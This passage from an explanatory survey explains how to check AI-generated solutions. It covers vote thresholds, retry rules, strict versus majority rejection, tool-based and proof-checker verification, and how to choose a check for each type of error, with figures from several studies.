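Agrawal and colleagues also calculated how reliable a check must be to justify overturning a majority. With four attempts at each of their school mathematics problems, an answer with three votes was right 77.8% of the time (odds of about 3.5 to 1), and an answer with one vote was right 9.7% of the time (about 0.11 to 1). A check that approves the one-vote answer therefore justifies choosing it over the three-vote answer only if the check is at least 32 times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one.

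Models checking their own attempts were only 1.6 times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one, while a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, was 47.5 times as likely. Accordingly, self-checking lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points on three sets of problems, while checking by the larger model with the same prompt raised it by 3.5 to 5.9 points. The gain was 5.6 to 12.7 points when the larger model could reason freely instead of filling in a structured form.

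The larger model was also a different kind of model, so the experiment doesn't show whether strength or difference mattered more. It also didn't include a comparison with more votes at equal cost. Agrawal and colleagues think extra votes would have gained less, because the fourth attempt had added only 0.6 to 1.4 points.

A similar calculation shows when to retry after a check reports an error. Let *R* be the chance that a retry repairs a wrong answer and *D* the chance that it damages a right one. If a share *p* of the reports are correct, retrying helps on average when *pR* is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*. Rearranging gives the rule in *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026):

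*p* > *D* / (*R* + *D*)

If retries repair 30% of wrong answers and damage 10% of right ones, more than a quarter of the error reports that trigger them must be correct for retries to fix more answers than they break. The agents that Luo and colleagues studied were well above that threshold, with 93% of their error reports correct.

### Rejecting if any check fails or if most do

A developer who uses several checks can reject a solution if it fails any of them or only if it fails most of them, which with two checks means both. In an invented example, a model writes 1,000 solutions, 200 of them wrong, and each of two checks rejects 60% of the wrong solutions and 10% of the right ones. In the last two rows, the checks' mistakes overlap more than they would by chance, so 30% of the wrong solutions pass both checks instead of 16%, and 6% of the right ones fail both instead of 1%.

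| | Wrong solutions rejected | Right solutions rejected | Accepted solutions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 120 | 80 | 90% |
| Either fails, independent checks | 168 | 152 | 95% |
| Both fail, independent checks | 72 | 8 | 86% |
| Either fails, overlapping checks | 140 | 112 | 92% |
| Both fail, overlapping checks | 100 | 48 | 88% |

The strict rule makes accepted solutions more reliable but discards more good work. Overlap reduces both effects.

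When errors are hard to find, adding more checks widens the gap between flagging an error if any check detects it and flagging it only if a majority do. If five independent checks each have a 30% chance of detecting an error, at least one will detect it 83% of the time, but a majority will do so only 16% of the time, which is less often than a single check would.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested the strict rule, which rejects a proof if any check fails, on proofs for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The rule kept improving results as the number of checks grew, while majority voting barely changed them. Their best method checked the whole proof first, then each half, then each quarter, and stopped when it found an error. On 1,000 proofs marked by people, it raised GPT-5-mini's detection rate from about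 66% to 82%, and its false alarm rate from 8% to 15%. Part of the gain may come from checking short passages closely rather than from the strict rule.

Huang, Tang and colleagues examined 20 supposed false alarms from GPT-5-mini and found ten critical errors and six minor ones that the human markers had missed. Of 20 from a smaller Qwen model, 18 were baseless. The strict rule is therefore safer with a model whose objections are usually sound.

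They also used these checks to help Gemini 3 Pro solve the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. The model scored 13 out of 42 without checks, 17 with twelve checks of the whole proof, and 22 with the method that divides the proof. The last method used about eight times as many tokens as solving without checks. Six problems are too few to estimate the gain precisely.

False alarms can matter more in other work. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a study of models reviewing hardware designs, found that the models routinely rejected correct designs. It describes this as the failure most likely to make a reviewer unusable. Asking the models for their reasoning before their verdict brought the largest improvement.

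### Tools and what they leave unchecked

A calculator check will catch 12 × 15 = 170, however plausible the surrounding text. Automatic checks can also be fast. Those in *Catch It Where It Happens* took 22 to 25 milliseconds each, and most of the overhead came from the model revising its work. After receiving the feedback, the model corrected between 21% and 51% of the wrong answers in which the checks had found an error.

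Such checks can flag correct steps as errors if they leave out the problem's assumptions. For example, √(*x*²) = *x* is false for negative *x* but true in a problem where *x* is a length.

A model can write its own checking programs, as in BiVerify. In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) had a model write small programs to judge answers, then searched for the most useful combination. Giving a model these programs as a tool raised its accuracy by up to 17 points. But models don't always use their tools. The code reviewers in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* ran code in only about 8% of their turns, so a developer may need to require them to run it.

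Tests can be wrong too. In *RTLReviewBench*, faulty simulation tests at first made the models appear to share a blind spot.

A proof checker such as Lean gives stronger assurance, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. But a person or a model must first translate the problem and the proof into a formal language. Huang, Tang and colleagues cite a 2025 system that needed, on average, hundreds of model calls and millions of tokens to solve one university competition problem this way. The checker also doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the original question. If the translation of the pencil problem leaves out the discount, the checker will accept a proof that the shop receives £80.

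For reports and spreadsheets, access to the source files may be the most useful tool. VeriHarness gives a model this access and has it investigate both the claims its attempts disagree on and the claims they agree on. In one illustration, three attempts all report a company's revenue in dollars, but the figure in the source is in euros. A separate part of the check looks for requirements that every attempt left out.

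When the same model produced and checked the work, VeriHarness scored an average of 6.2 points higher than a single attempt with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 6.4 points higher with Claude Opus 4.8. Some of this gain came from having ten attempts to choose from, but VeriHarness also chose better than majority voting among the same ten. Selection improved only about half as much when the model had the same files and tools but no instructions on what to check.

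### Matching the check to the error

The table suggests a first check for each type of error.

| Error | Check to try first | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Local slip, such as 12 × 15 = 170 | Run the calculation or a test. If no tool is available, repeat the forward check | Experiments |
| Inherited error | Find the first faulty step with a forward check, then redo everything after it | Experiments for finding the step, argument for redoing the rest |
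| Omitted condition | List the question's conditions and find where the solution uses each one | Argument, though experiments show that naming a missing item helps |
| Misread problem | Give the original question to a stronger model or to a person | Experiments for the stronger model, argument for the person |

When resources are limited, repeating a forward check is often the best choice. It needs no new tool, translation or second model, and the checks can run at the same time. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, reused the documents with planted errors and found that two fresh reviews by Claude together caught 42.7% of the errors, compared with 27.1% for one. Replacing the second review with one by GPT-5.4 raised the figure to 56.7%. That was not significantly more than two GPT-5.4 reviews caught, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than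 from using two different models.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) offers some further support for forward checks. When three models checked their own solutions, they judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly. They therefore did at least better than a checker that accepted every step, whose score would equal the share of steps written correctly.

Whether to repeat a check or switch to a different one depends on how much compute each takes and how quickly repeated checks stop finding new errors. Suppose a forward check finds 25% of the remaining errors, and a different check finds 50% but takes four times as much compute. If every error is equally hard to find and the forward checks are independent, four of them find 68%, so repeating is better. But if forward checks can never find half of the errors, and find each of the others 50% of the time, the first check still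 finds 25% but four find only 47%, so the different check is slightly better. A developer can distinguish the two cases by planting errors and counting how many new ones the third and fourth forward checks find. Out of every 100 planted errors, these two checks together find about 25 new ones in the first case and about 9 in the second.
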